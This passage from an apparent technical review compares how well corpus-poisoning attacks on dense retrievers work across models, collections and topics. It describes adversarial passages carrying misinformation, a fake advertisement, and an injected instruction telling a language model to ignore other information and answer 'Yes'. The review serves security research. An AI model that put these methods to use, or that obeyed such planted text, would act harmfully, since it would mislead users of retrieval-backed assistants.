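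That conclusion shouldn't be extended to poisoning, because they didn't attack the retrained model. A misspelling moves one query vector, while an adversarial passage exploits what many query vectors have in common, so a change that doesn't help with misspellings could still help against poisoning. In the simplified case, the fall in average cosine would reduce the match a genuine passage needs from 0.47 to 0.27, which should make the attack harder. Running the attack on the model before and after retraining would test this directly.

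### How far this explains transfer to other domains

Because of how dense retrieval works, an adversarial passage's vector keeps its length and direction in a new collection, but it remains to be shown that these properties account for the cross-domain success rates. Zhong and colleagues found long vectors, successful clipping and high transfer rates on the same retriever, but they measured vector length and the effect of clipping only on NQ. Clipping would also lower the same passages' scores on FiQA, but it would cut the 94.1% success rate there to almost nothing only if FiQA's genuine passages score high enough to outrank them.

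A passage can transfer without extra vector length. ANCE's vectors barely vary in length, yet Su and colleagues' single passages from MS MARCO succeeded on most Quora and NFCorpus queries, so those passages must have relied on direction. The test used small or reduced collections, and the same attack did much worse on FiQA, so a good direction doesn't guarantee success in every domain.

High scores aren't enough for a passage to transfer either. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-query tests, optimised passages averaged an inner product of 3.45 on Contriever and 3.65 on Contriever-ms, so scores can be inflated about equally on both retrievers. But Su and colleagues' single passages from NQ reached 64.9% of FiQA queries on Contriever and only 4.9% on Contriever-ms. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO may have raised the scores of genuine passages or spread the queries out. The two teams used different attacks,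 so this comparison is only suggestive.

Vector length may also help explain why some domains are harder to attack than others. Thakur and colleagues found that longer documents tend to get longer vectors under the inner product, so adversarial passages should face stronger competition in a collection of long texts. Zhong and colleagues' results for passages from NQ fit this. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of queries in the five target collections whose texts average between 11 and 132 words, and on 70% to 90% in the three that average over 160 words (TREC-COVID, ArguAna and SCIDOCS). The pattern is weaker for passages from MS MARCO, which succeeded on 100% of TREC-COVID queries. ArguAna and SCIDOCS also have the most unusual queries, so their lower success rates may have little to do with text length. Measuring the vector lengths of genuine passages in each collection would be a simple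 first check.

The shared-direction argument could also explain the results in the same two domains. NQ and MS MARCO consist mostly of questions and search queries, so the mean of their vectors may partly represent what questions have in common. The vectors of paper titles and whole arguments may have less of that component. A researcher could test this by repeating the 2023 transfer experiment after subtracting the mean query vector from every query vector. If attack success on FiQA fell sharply while ordinary retrieval stayed about the same, the shared component would be responsible for much of the transfer.

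## Which retrieval models are vulnerable

Detailed cross-domain results exist for only five retrievers, but researchers have attacked many more on held-out queries from the source domain. Success rates in these source-domain tests range from 0% to nearly 100%. They depend on the quality of the attack as well as the retriever, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the retriever is robust.

### The five older retrievers

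In 2023, Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages on NQ against each of five retrievers. Li and colleagues reproduced the work in 2025, running the original code once with 50 passages and their own faster version five times. The table gives the success rates on held-out NQ queries as percentages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Retriever | 2023 result | Original code, 2025 | Faster version, 2025 |
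|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 (0.2) |
| Contriever-ms | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 (2.4) |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 (0.7) |
| DPR-mul | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 (0.7) |
| DPR-nq | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 (0.4) |

The order of the retrievers is the same in all three columns, but the rates for Contriever-ms changed greatly. In 2023 this fine-tuned version looked much safer than the original Contriever, especially on MS MARCO, where the attack reached 34.9% of queries for Contriever-ms and 98.6% for Contriever. When Li and colleagues ran the same code, they measured 95.3% for Contriever-ms and 97.7% for Contriever. Fine-tuning on labelled queries therefore seems to give little protection against 50 adversarial passages.

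The gap is even larger for a single passage on NQ, which succeeded on 0.5% of queries against Contriever-ms in 2023 and 48.4% in 2025. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the older figure and asked about it but had received no reply. But all six rates they measured for Contriever-ms with the original code were higher than the published ones, so a single typo can't be the whole explanation.

The MS MARCO rates also have a wide margin of error. In the 2025 run of the original code, every rate for 50 passages is a multiple of 1/43, so the run seems to have used only 43 queries, like the 2024 experiment by Su and colleagues. That is enough to distinguish 95% from 35%, but not to rank retrievers whose rates differ by a few points.

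### ColBERT and BM25

The five retrievers above represent each text by one vector. ColBERT, another retriever from 2020, keeps a vector for every token. If $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are the token vectors of the query and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those of the passage, the score is

$$\text{score}(q,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{1 \le j \le n} u_i^\top v_j$$

For each query token, only the best match in the passage counts towards the score. If a query has two tokens whose best matches score 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 1.1. An adversarial passage can raise this total by including a token that matches the second query token better, without having to move one passage vector closer to the whole query.

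Longer passages help an attacker more against ColBERT than against Contriever-ms. With 50 passages optimised on NQ, Zhong and colleagues measured 11.5% success against ColBERT for passages of 50 tokens and 20.1% for passages of 250. Against Contriever-ms, passages of 100 tokens did no better than passages of 50. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a score computed from many vectors is less sensitive to a change in one token. Another possible explanation is that a longer passage can closely match more of the words that occur in queries.

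ColBERT's 11.5% was lower than any single-vector model's rate in 2023, but the single-vector DPR-nq had a rate of 7.0% in the 2025 run. It is therefore unclear whether using many vectors is a better defence than using one.

Gupta tested the newer ColBERTv2 with meaningless strings, each optimised for one query. The strings outscored the best relevant passage for 39.5% of FiQA queries and 2.3% of ArguAna queries, lower rates than against any of the five single-vector retrievers in the same study. But outscoring the best relevant passage is a demanding criterion. On six of the seven datasets, the median rank of the strings was 17 or better, so at least half of them would have passed a top-20 test.

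The broad attack failed against BM25, which matches words. Fifty passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised for the BM25 score itself had a success rate of 0%, as did 50 passages optimised against Contriever when BM25 did the ranking. The passages optimised for BM25 were texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, because thousands of different questions have little in common except such words. BM25 gives these words low weight because they occur in many passages, and each repetition of a word adds less to the score.

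BM25 can still be easy to manipulate for a single query, but with different texts from those that fool a dense retriever. In a control test by Gupta, BM25 ranked a text that just repeated the query's words first for 98.8% of SciFact queries. The meaningless strings contained none of the longer query words, and BM25 ranked only 1.9% of them first.

### Eight retrievers in 2026

In 2026, Li and colleagues attacked eight retrievers with the faster version of HotFlip, using 50 passages for each dataset. The table shows success rates on held-out queries, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

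| Retriever | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | 94.8 (1.0) | 89.3 (1.6) | 99.5 (0.1) |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 (1.1) | 6.1 (0.3) | 55.0 (0.9) |
| DIVER | 20.7 (0.6) | 8.4 (0.3) | 13.5 (0.4) |
| Linq | 14.8 (0.7) | 0.7 (0.2) | 43.8 (0.6) |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 (1.0) | 10.1 (1.9) | 24.1 (1.6) |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 (0.6) | 0.3 (0.1) | 11.0 (1.7) |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 (1.0) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.7 (0.2) |
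| GTE | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of these rates measures cross-domain transfer, because the source and test queries came from the same dataset. A retriever can behave very differently in another domain. ReasonEmbed's ranking quality, on a scale of 0 to 100, is 42.5 for Wikipedia collections but only 4.5 for collections from online communities, where Qwen3 scores 39.8. Its success rates on Wikipedia questions are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work on FiQA or Quora.

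Li and colleagues conclude that retrievers built on large language models are more robust to corpus poisoning than those built on encoder-only models such as BERT. This conclusion depends on which encoder-only retrievers are compared. They used Contriever-ms and BGE-M3, the two most vulnerable on NQ in the table. DPR-nq, an encoder-only retriever from 2020, had a rate of 12.0% on NQ when the team attacked it with their faster method in 2025. Of the retrievers built on large language models, DIVER and Linq were more vulnerable than DPR-nq, ReasonEmbed was about the same, and only Qwen3, ReasonIR and GTE were clearly more robust.

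Which retrievers are most vulnerable also depends on the dataset. DIVER was more vulnerable than Linq on NQ and MS MARCO but much less vulnerable on HotpotQA. Linq was almost immune on MS MARCO, but the attack reached 43.8% of its queries on HotpotQA. HotpotQA's collection is about twice as large as NQ's, so collection size doesn't explain why HotpotQA is so easy to attack.

HotpotQA questions need facts from several paragraphs, so one genuine passage usually answers only part of the question. This may lower the scores that an adversarial passage has to beat.

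### Whether larger models are safer

The Qwen3 retriever comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest to 11.0% for the largest, and Li and colleagues found the same trend on MS MARCO. On NQ, the middle model was slightly less vulnerable than the largest.

This is the best evidence that size helps, since it compares models from the same family. But it covers only three models, and the attack may have been less thorough on the larger ones. A search that works well on a model with 110 million parameters may need different settings, or more time, on a model 70 times as large. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspected a similar problem when their attack, GASLITE, did somewhat worse against Stella, a retriever with 1.5 billion parameters. They had designed it for smaller models and expected that tuning it for larger ones would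 improve the results.

Size and base model don't determine how vulnerable a retriever is. ReasonEmbed uses the same base language model as the Qwen3 retriever, yet attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often on all three datasets. Their training differs, which might explain the gap, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

Li and colleagues also looked in the model weights for a predictor of vulnerability to poisoning. They calculated the average spectral norm, which measures how much the weight matrices can stretch a vector. In theory, a model with smaller norms should react less to small changes in its input. Across seven retrievers, the correlation with poisoning was 0.39 on MS MARCO and close to zero on NQ and HotpotQA, so this measure is of little use for choosing a model.

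### What a rate of 0% means

GTE's success rate of 0.0% on NQ means that at most eight of 17,260 attempts succeeded (five runs of 3,452 queries), since nine would round to 0.1%. GTE's training is not public, and Li and colleagues do not establish why it is robust.

The rate could be low because no passage can match enough GTE queries at once, or because HotFlip failed to find passages that do. Experiments on other retrievers show that HotFlip can miss a great deal. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their broad, untargeted attacks on nine retrievers. The table gives the percentage of held-out MS MARCO queries for which at least one of 100 passages reached the top ten, and the last column gives the same rate for their ideal vectors, which match the cluster means exactly.

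| Retriever | Scoring | 2023 attack | GASLITE | Ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Inner product | 4.4 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Contriever-ms | Inner product | 2.3 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 2.1 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| ANCE | Inner product | 5.1 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
| E5 | Cosine | 1.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| MPNet (inner-product version) | Inner product | 1.2 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 0.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
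| MiniLM | Cosine | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| MPNet (cosine version) | Cosine | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

All nine retrievers look fairly safe under the 2023 attack, and ANCE appears slightly more vulnerable than Contriever. Under GASLITE, the rate for Contriever is seven times that for ANCE. A weak attack can therefore make all the retrievers look too safe and rank them in the wrong order. The stricter test conditions described earlier probably explain part of the 2023 method's poor results.

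The ideal vectors help separate the two explanations for a low rate. Arctic's rate is 18.6% mostly because suitable text is hard to find, since the ideal vectors would reach 81.1% of queries. For MiniLM and the cosine version of MPNet, even the ideal vectors reach hardly any queries. These vectors are not a strict upper limit, so an attacker might do better by dividing the queries differently or adding more passages.

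The rates rise if we count lower ranks. GASLITE passages reached the top 100 for 58.0% of queries against Arctic and 56.0% against E5, but only 7.7% against MiniLM. This matters for systems that retrieve 100 candidates and use another model to choose among them.

Attack success rates also rise on an easier dataset. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the attack with NQ as both source and target, GASLITE's top-ten rate was 45.4% against E5, 41.3% against ANCE and 3.7% against MiniLM. They attribute the increase to MS MARCO's more difficult mix of queries. NQ's smaller collection probably also contributed to the increase.

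No comparable result exists for the GTE model with the 0% rate. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked GTE-ModernBERT, which has a related name but a different base model, and got an adversarial passage ranked first for each of 50 individually targeted queries. That is weak evidence about broad attacks on the larger GTE. Inserting ideal vectors into a collection indexed with the larger model would be more informative. GTE's 0% would mostly reflect a weak search if those vectors reached many queries, while GTE would resemble MiniLM if they reached almost none.

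### Meaningless strings can still come first

Most of the newer retrievers score by cosine similarity, but they can still be easy to fool when an attacker targets a single query. The table shows the percentage of 256 sampled queries for which Gupta's string, optimised for that query alone, outscored the best relevant passage.

| Retriever | SciFact | SCIDOCS | FiQA | ArguAna | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
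| E5 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| Contriever | 95.6 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 75.9 | 99.0 |
| BGE-base | 85.2 | 87.1 | 80.7 | 45.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 84.0 | 95.3 | 68.8 | 42.2 | 92.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 82.4 | 94.9 | 67.6 | 19.1 | 94.1 |

Two more datasets, both from online forums, gave broadly similar results. In 28 of the 35 combinations of retriever and dataset, the string's median rank in the full collection was 1. For the SciFact claim that cognitive behavioural therapy can treat insomnia, E5 gave a jumble of punctuation and letters a cosine similarity of 0.914, compared with 0.854 for the best relevant abstract.

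Gupta scored Contriever by cosine similarity as well, so vector length did not affect the results. These results are consistent with the failure of Zhong and colleagues' passages under cosine similarity, because those passages had to match thousands of queries and relied on length to do so, while a string aimed at one query can rank highly through its direction alone.

Letters make the strings more effective, even though the strings contain almost no words. When the program could use only digits and symbols, success on SciFact fell from 98.4% to 44.1% against E5 and from 95.3% to 56.6% against Contriever. Strings without letters still outscored every relevant abstract for about half the claims.

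The same small Qwen3 model was also a target of the broad attacks of 2026, where 50 passages reached 25.1% of HotpotQA queries. The datasets and criteria differ, but the contrast with the high rates for single queries suggests that the difficulty of matching many queries with one vector protects Qwen3, rather than an ability to recognise nonsense. An adversarial passage must match many queries to transfer to other domains, so the high single-query rates don't imply that such passages would transfer.

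Testing one query at a time would also help interpret the GTE result. If HotFlip couldn't find a successful passage even for a single query, we could infer little about GTE from the 0% success rate in the broad attack.

### Passages seldom work on another model

Zhong and colleagues found that adversarial passages transferred slightly between similar models, with success rates under 0.5%, and not at all between different model families. In 2025, Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test with passages from NQ and concluded that HotFlip does not generalise well across models.

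In 2026, Li and colleagues tested 56 pairs of source and target models on each of three datasets, and every success rate was below 1%. Even Contriever-ms, which is very easy to attack directly, almost never returned passages made for another model.

A likely reason is that the optimisation exploits the details of one encoder. The odd words in a passage raise its score because of how that model turns tokens into a vector, so they need not raise it in another model. Li and colleagues name differences in architecture, training and embedding geometry as possible causes, but do not test them separately.

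Ben-Tov and Sharif found some transfer of GASLITE passages between related models, namely Contriever and Contriever-ms, the two versions of MPNet, and E5 and Arctic, which was trained starting from E5. Transfer was weaker when the passages targeted a broad range of queries than when they targeted a single topic. Cross-domain attacks rely on broad passages, so this exception is less serious than it first appears.

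The strings made for single queries didn't transfer well either. When Gupta moved them between E5, BGE-base and Contriever, they outscored the best relevant passage for at most 4.3% of FiQA queries. When Contriever searched FiQA, strings made for E5 had an average rank of 29,364, which is about the middle of the collection and no better than the average for randomly chosen passages.

Gupta identifies NFCorpus as the main exception, with success rates between 11.3% and 35.2% across models. These rates are probably due more to NFCorpus than to the strings. Under BGE-base, strings made for E5 ranked 289th on average among NFCorpus's 3,633 articles (top 8%). They ranked higher on SciFact, at 190th among 5,183 (top 4%), but outscored the best relevant passage more often on NFCorpus (22.3% compared with 8.6%). Relevant passages in NFCorpus have lower scores, so a string can beat them without being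 especially close to the query.

### What direct-transfer tests leave out

In all of these tests, the researchers moved passages to a new model without adapting them. An attacker who can't download the target model could instead train a substitute that imitates it, then optimise passages on the substitute. Li and colleagues didn't test this because a poor substitute would make the target look safer than it is, and imitating several large retrievers is expensive. They warn that with a faithful substitute, the success rate might come much closer to the white-box rate.

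The substitute might have to be very faithful, because fine-tuning Contriever changed it enough to defeat a broad attack in 2023. But GASLITE's better results between related models suggest that a stronger attack could tolerate larger differences. Ben-Tov and Sharif also didn't optimise their passages for transfer, so their results may understate what is possible.

Direct-transfer tests also exclude attackers who can query the target repeatedly. Gupta's program needs only the retriever's scores, not its weights or gradients. Across three retrievers and five datasets, the strings it produced outscored the best relevant passage in 59.1% of cases after 5,000 attempted changes per query and in 88.6% after the maximum of 50,000.

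Services that return embeddings on request reveal more to an attacker than an ordinary search page does, because anyone with two vectors can calculate their similarity. A search page usually shows results without scores and ranks only texts already in the collection.

Access to scores might also be enough for a broad attack on a weak retriever, since the random-replacement attack by Su and colleagues uses no gradients and did well against Contriever. Keeping the weights secret may therefore do little to protect a model as vulnerable as Contriever if attackers can obtain its scores.

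### One open model, many collections

The failure of cross-model transfer protects a collection only if its operator uses a different model from the attacker's, and many operators use the same one. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that by February 2025, MiniLM had been downloaded more than 300 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and appeared in more than 70,000 code projects on GitHub. It is also the default retriever in OpenWebUI, a chat application that answers questions from a user's own documents. Downloads overstate the number of collections that use MiniLM, since one system may download it many times, but the number of collections must still be large.

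An attacker can download MiniLM, optimise one set of passages without contacting any of these systems, and then try the same set against all of them.

Ben-Tov and Sharif showed that adversarial passages made for one collection can work in another. They took ten passages they had made for MiniLM from MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter, planted them in the text of the seven novels, and loaded the books into OpenWebUI, which did its own chunking. At least one adversarial passage appeared in the top three results for 13 of 20 new questions, compared with one of 20 when they planted only the message without the optimised text. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The questions and the books were both about Harry Potter, so the experiment did not test transfer to a new subject.

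When collections on different subjects use the same retrieval model, the risk to all of them depends on how well that model resists broad attacks. MiniLM is one of the hardest models to attack this way, so its popularity would probably be little help to an attacker trying to disrupt finance and science collections with the same passages. The attacker would have a better chance if those collections used E5.

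Fine-tuning an open model may defeat passages made for the public version, as the 2023 results for Contriever and Contriever-ms suggest. But some GASLITE passages carried over between related models, so this defence is uncertain and operators would need to test it on the model they use.

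## Passages that target one topic or carry a message

A passage can reach the top results and still be of little use to an attacker. The text that Zhong and colleagues optimised for basketball questions appears in the results, but it is a meaningless jumble of words. An attacker who wants to spread a false claim or give a language model an instruction has to include the claim or instruction in the passage and optimise only the words around it. A single vector represents the whole passage, so the added message can make it harder to retrieve.

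### What a fixed message costs

Zhong and colleagues measured how much including a fixed message reduces the attack's success on Contriever. Their passages opened with a nine-word claim that the government is poisoning people with chemtrails, and the search could change only the words after it. The table gives the success rates on held-out NQ queries as percentages.

| Number of passages | No message | Fixed message |
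|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 98.1 | 59.6 |

Adding the message lowered the score by 72.5 points with one passage and 38.5 points with ten. Very little of this drop comes from the starting text. The search began from placeholder tokens after the message instead of real prose, but with ten passages that change alone lowered the score by only 2.3 points. A shortage of free tokens is also unlikely to be the cause, because the message leaves well over 20 of the 50 tokens free, and 20 were enough against Contriever-ms. More likely, the message moves the passage's vector. Contriever averages the token vectors, so nine words of ordinary prose shorten that average and turn it towards a subject that few of the queries are about.

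Zhong and colleagues suggest that users would see the message after two or three queries. That is about right for ten passages, which put the message in the results for 59.6% of queries. If we treat queries as independent, 84% of users would have the message in their results within two queries and 93% within three. With one passage, it would take eight or nine queries on average. Users would also have to read all 20 results to be sure of seeing it.

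Both the source and the test queries came from NQ, and the passages that reached 94% of financial questions carried no message, so that figure may not hold for misinformation. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE passages are better evidence, because they opened with toxic statements unrelated to the queries and still transferred to other datasets.

### Three levels of knowledge about the queries

The narrower the range of queries a passage has to match, the easier it is to include a message. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish attackers by what they know about the queries:

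- An attacker who "knows all" has the exact queries, often just one.
- An attacker who "knows what" has a topic and a sample of queries about it, and wants to reach other queries on the same topic.
- An attacker who "knows (almost) nothing" has a sample of general queries and wants to reach unseen queries on any subject.

They consider the second case the most realistic. Someone spreading a claim about a public figure wants to reach people who search for that figure, but can't know exactly what they will type.

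When GASLITE was given the exact query, its passage ranked first for all the sampled MS MARCO queries on each of the nine main retrievers, even though it opened with an unrelated toxic statement. The statement alone never reached the top ten, but adding the query's own words put it there for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. On two newer retrievers, Stella and the smallest Qwen3 model, GASLITE's passage always reached the top ten and ranked first for 96% of queries.

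General queries were much harder to target. Even with 100 passages, the attack reached the top ten for fewer than 20% of them on seven of the nine retrievers.

### Ten passages on one topic

For the topic attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight nouns: Potter (as in Harry Potter), iPhone, vaccine, sandwich, flower, mortgage, Boston and golf. Each appears in 116 to 494 MS MARCO queries. They used half of these queries for optimisation and the other half for testing. Each passage opened with a negative statement about the topic, such as a claim that sandwiches are boring, followed by 100 optimised tokens.

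They inserted the passages into the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages, of which ten make up about 0.0001%. The table shows the percentage of held-out queries with an adversarial passage in the top ten, averaged over the eight topics, with the standard deviation between topics in brackets. They tested the three newer retrievers only with ten passages.

| Retriever | One passage | Ten passages |
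|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9 (0.2) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| Contriever-ms | 99.2 (1.0) | 99.9 (0.3) |
| Arctic | 51.4 (18.1) | 79.0 (11.0) |
| E5 | 42.6 (10.3) | 70.4 (9.3) |
| ANCE | 29.2 (15.7) | 61.0 (14.4) |
| MPNet (inner-product version) | 24.7 (11.5) | 55.6 (8.1) |
| GTE-ModernBERT | – | 53.5 (14.3) |
| GTR-T5 | 17.0 (10.9) | 45.0 (13.3) |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | – | 43.0 (17.0) |
| MiniLM | 12.4 (10.3) | 37.9 (15.3) |
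| MPNet (cosine version) | 5.0 (3.4) | 26.5 (13.2) |
| Stella (1.5 billion) | – | 20.3 (9.3) |

MiniLM resists broad attacks almost completely, but ten passages reached the top ten for more than a third of its queries on a single topic. Many of the failures were close, since ten passages reached the top 100 for nearly every topic query on all nine main retrievers. A better search would probably not raise the top-ten rates much, because the GASLITE passages already achieved most of what the ideal vectors did.

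Ben-Tov and Sharif describe GTE-ModernBERT and Qwen3 as about as vulnerable as the average of the nine main retrievers. That average is 64%, but it falls to 54% without the two Contriever models. GTE-ModernBERT's rate is close to 54%, and Qwen3's is well below it. Ben-Tov and Sharif call Stella slightly more robust, although its rate is lower than that of any main retriever.

Success varies widely between topics. On Qwen3, the attack reached 74% of the Harry Potter queries but only 26% of the iPhone queries. Harry Potter was the easiest of the eight topics on all three newer retrievers, so demonstrations that use only this topic may overstate how well such attacks work in general.

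Readable text about the topic works much less well than optimised text. In one comparison on E5, a language model summarised the top genuine results for the sample queries, and these summaries replaced the optimised tokens. Ten of these passages reached 18% of the Harry Potter queries and 2% of the mortgage queries, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE. An attacker doesn't need a sample of real queries to optimise passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model invent about 250 queries per topic, and passages made from these sometimes did about as well as those made from real queries.

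Adding a message lowered the success rate only slightly in this setting. With one passage on E5 and three topics, text without a message reached the top ten for 59% of the queries used in the optimisation, and text that followed a message did so for 53%. This loss of six points is far smaller than the 72.5 points lost in the 2023 test. The difference may arise because the GASLITE message was about the topic of the queries, because the queries were more alike, or because the search and the retriever were different. No experiment has separated these causes.

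### Topic queries unlike those used in the attack

Some test queries on a topic may nearly repeat the ones used in the optimisation. Popular questions, such as the price of an iPhone X, turn up in both halves of the data. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that such pairs exist but that few are as similar as paraphrases of the same sentence. They then reran the test on the 30% of held-out queries that were least similar to any query used in the attack, and report the results for two topics:

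| Topic | All held-out queries | Least similar 30% | Other 70% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 64% | 57% | 67% |
| Mortgage | 72% | 59% | 78% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, gives a fairer comparison because the full set includes the least similar queries. By that comparison, the difference is about 10 points for iPhone and 19 for mortgage. Both differences are uncertain because the least similar groups contain only about 67 and 53 queries.

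Near-repeats therefore account for only part of the attack's success. But all of these queries still contain the topic word, so they test whether a passage about mortgages is retrieved for unusual questions about mortgages, not whether it would be retrieved for questions about golf.

### A new collection is not a new topic

If we move a Harry Potter passage to another collection, it is ranked against different genuine passages, but the queries are still about Harry Potter. If we test it on finance questions, the queries change too, and the passage's vector no longer points towards them. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their topic passages only on a new collection with queries about the same topic.

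The OpenWebUI test described earlier, in which the Harry Potter passages came up for 13 of 20 questions about the novels, changed the type of question as well as the collection. MS MARCO users tend to ask for facts, such as which actor played a character, while the new questions were matters of judgement, such as whether Harry is egotistic. The message called him self-absorbed, so it was relevant to some of these questions, but it rarely came up without the optimised text.

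The application's language model, GPT-4o mini, received the message for 13 of the 20 questions and gave a negative view of Harry in seven of its 20 answers. It therefore received the message without adopting its view for at least six questions.

In another test, with much stronger competition, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and wrote an absurd advertisement for it, claiming, for example, that the phone deletes its owner's most important photos. They added 200 passages promoting real brands to MS MARCO and used E5 to search the collection for answers to generated questions about buying a phone. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten. Ten optimised versions reached it for 76% of held-out questions, about as often as passages mentioning the iPhone (75%), although roughly 115,000 passages in the collection mention the iPhone or related terms. The attacker had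 a sample of the generated questions, so this was not a test of transfer to a new topic either.

The earlier example of a shared direction shows why a passage that targets one topic may do badly on others. Suppose again that a finance query is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a science query is at (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the first coordinate is the direction all queries share. The table gives the inner products of these queries with two possible adversarial passages.

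| Passage | Finance query | Science query |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at finance, (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Aimed at the shared direction, (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the 20th-best genuine passage scores 0.7 in both collections, the finance passage ranks in the top 20 only for the finance query, while the other passage does so for both queries. If the 20th-best scores 0.9, the finance passage still ranks in the top 20 for the finance query, but the other passage does so for neither. Targeting one topic makes an attack stronger within that topic but less likely to transfer to others.

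Contriever could be an exception, because a passage with a long enough vector might be retrieved for unrelated questions whatever topic it targets. A researcher could test this by inserting the existing Harry Potter passages into FiQA and running the finance queries.

### A topic attack on a commercial model

In all these experiments, the attacker had the retriever's weights. *TROPT*, published by the same researchers in June 2026, tests an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a commercial model whose weights are not public, using only the embeddings that the service returns. A parallel attack on E5 used gradients as usual.

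The Harry Potter test mentioned earlier used these two models. Ten passages in a collection of about 8 million, each carrying a malicious statement, reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of held-out queries. That is only 45 to 47 of 62 queries, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. Even so, the similar results suggest that keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection against a topic attack if anyone can buy embeddings from it.

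The evidence on commercial models is still limited. The software can also connect to the Gemini and Voyage embedding services, but the demonstration covers neither. It uses only the Harry Potter topic, which was the easiest one on Qwen3, GTE-ModernBERT and Stella, so success on mortgages or vaccines could be much lower.

The search method also matters. *TROPT* compares 14 methods for finding text that steers a model, first on chatbots and then on topic attacks against four embedding models. HotFlip, the basis of the 2023 attack, came last on chatbots, and the methods ranked very similarly on embedding models (correlation of 0.94). The best gradient-free method matched a widely used gradient method on chatbots, which makes the result on the OpenAI model less surprising.

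### Malicious text in eleven collections

If malicious text often reached the top results by chance, an attacker wouldn't need to optimise it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026) tests how often this happens on 11 BEIR collections, with 100 queries from each. For each query, the researchers inserted one malicious text telling a language model to ignore all other information and answer "Yes", then checked whether GTE-ModernBERT returned it in the top five.

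The message alone never reached the top five in any collection, but it nearly always did with a short optimised opening. Five to ten tokens were enough for almost perfect success on seven collections: NFCorpus, NQ, SciFact, HotpotQA, DBPedia, SCIDOCS and FEVER. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but success there typically passed 80% with about 15 tokens. On ArguAna, putting the query before the message worked only about 20% of the time.

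The researchers built each text for a known query and tested it on that same query, so the results describe 1,100 separate attacks. Although the test covers many domains, it does not measure cross-domain transfer, because no text had to work in a second collection or for a second query.

The size of the collection had no visible effect on success. Competition from genuine documents mattered more. The researchers measured it as the query's cosine similarity to the fifth-ranked genuine document, which averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus. On MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 where it failed.

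The almost perfect success on SCIDOCS helps explain why broad passages did relatively badly there in 2023. Adversarial passages can evidently outrank the genuine papers when the attacker knows the query, so the unusual form of the queries is a more likely cause than strong competition from those papers. However, the two experiments used different retrievers.

An attacker may also be able to change the message without repeating the optimisation. When the researchers put an opening optimised for one message before other messages, the cosine similarity to the query rose from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. A similarity of 0.76 would be enough to reach the top five in a collection with weak competition, but not for the hardest MS MARCO queries.

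Texts made for one query also worked on other retrieval models far more often than broad passages do. On FiQA, texts optimised on OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across eight models, including OpenAI's own. They succeeded less often on Contriever than on the others. Every individual rate in this comparison is a multiple of ten, so each may come from only ten queries. Gupta's single-query strings, however, hardly worked on other models. His program excluded the longer query words, while the openings of the FiQA texts could include them. Most retrievers score a text higher when it shares words with the query, which might explain some of the difference.

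Once the text was in the collection, between 10% and 100% of the answers changed to "Yes", depending on the language model and the collection.

### Breadth, number of passages and content

An attacker can compensate for a harder goal by adding passages. In the 2023 test, using ten passages instead of one raised success with a fixed message from 11.7% to 59.6%, while passages without a message had much less room to improve. On E5, the same increase raised the average success on a topic from 43% to 70%. But extra passages don't always make up for a broader target, since 100 passages aimed at general queries reached only 9.5% of them on the same retriever.

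A topic attack has a high success rate partly because the rate is measured on so few queries. The eight topics together cover about 2,500 of MS MARCO's roughly 500,000 queries, or 0.5%. With ten passages for each topic, an attacker would insert 80 passages into a collection searched by E5 and reach about 70% of those queries, or 0.35% of all queries. The 100 general passages would reach about 27 times as many. The topic attack is better for influencing people who search for a particular subject, such as vaccines, but the general passages would disrupt more searches.

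How useful cross-domain transfer is to an attacker also depends on the message. A false claim about mortgages matters mainly to people who ask about mortgages, so an attacker can optimise on mortgage queries from the start. Transfer is more useful for a message that works whatever the question is, such as an advertisement or an instruction to a language model. The instruction to answer "Yes" is one example, but the researchers tested it only in texts made for known queries. An experiment could put this instruction in passages optimised on general queries, insert them into finance and science collections, and measure how often it reaches a language model in a domain the attacker never studied.

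## Later pipeline stages and defences

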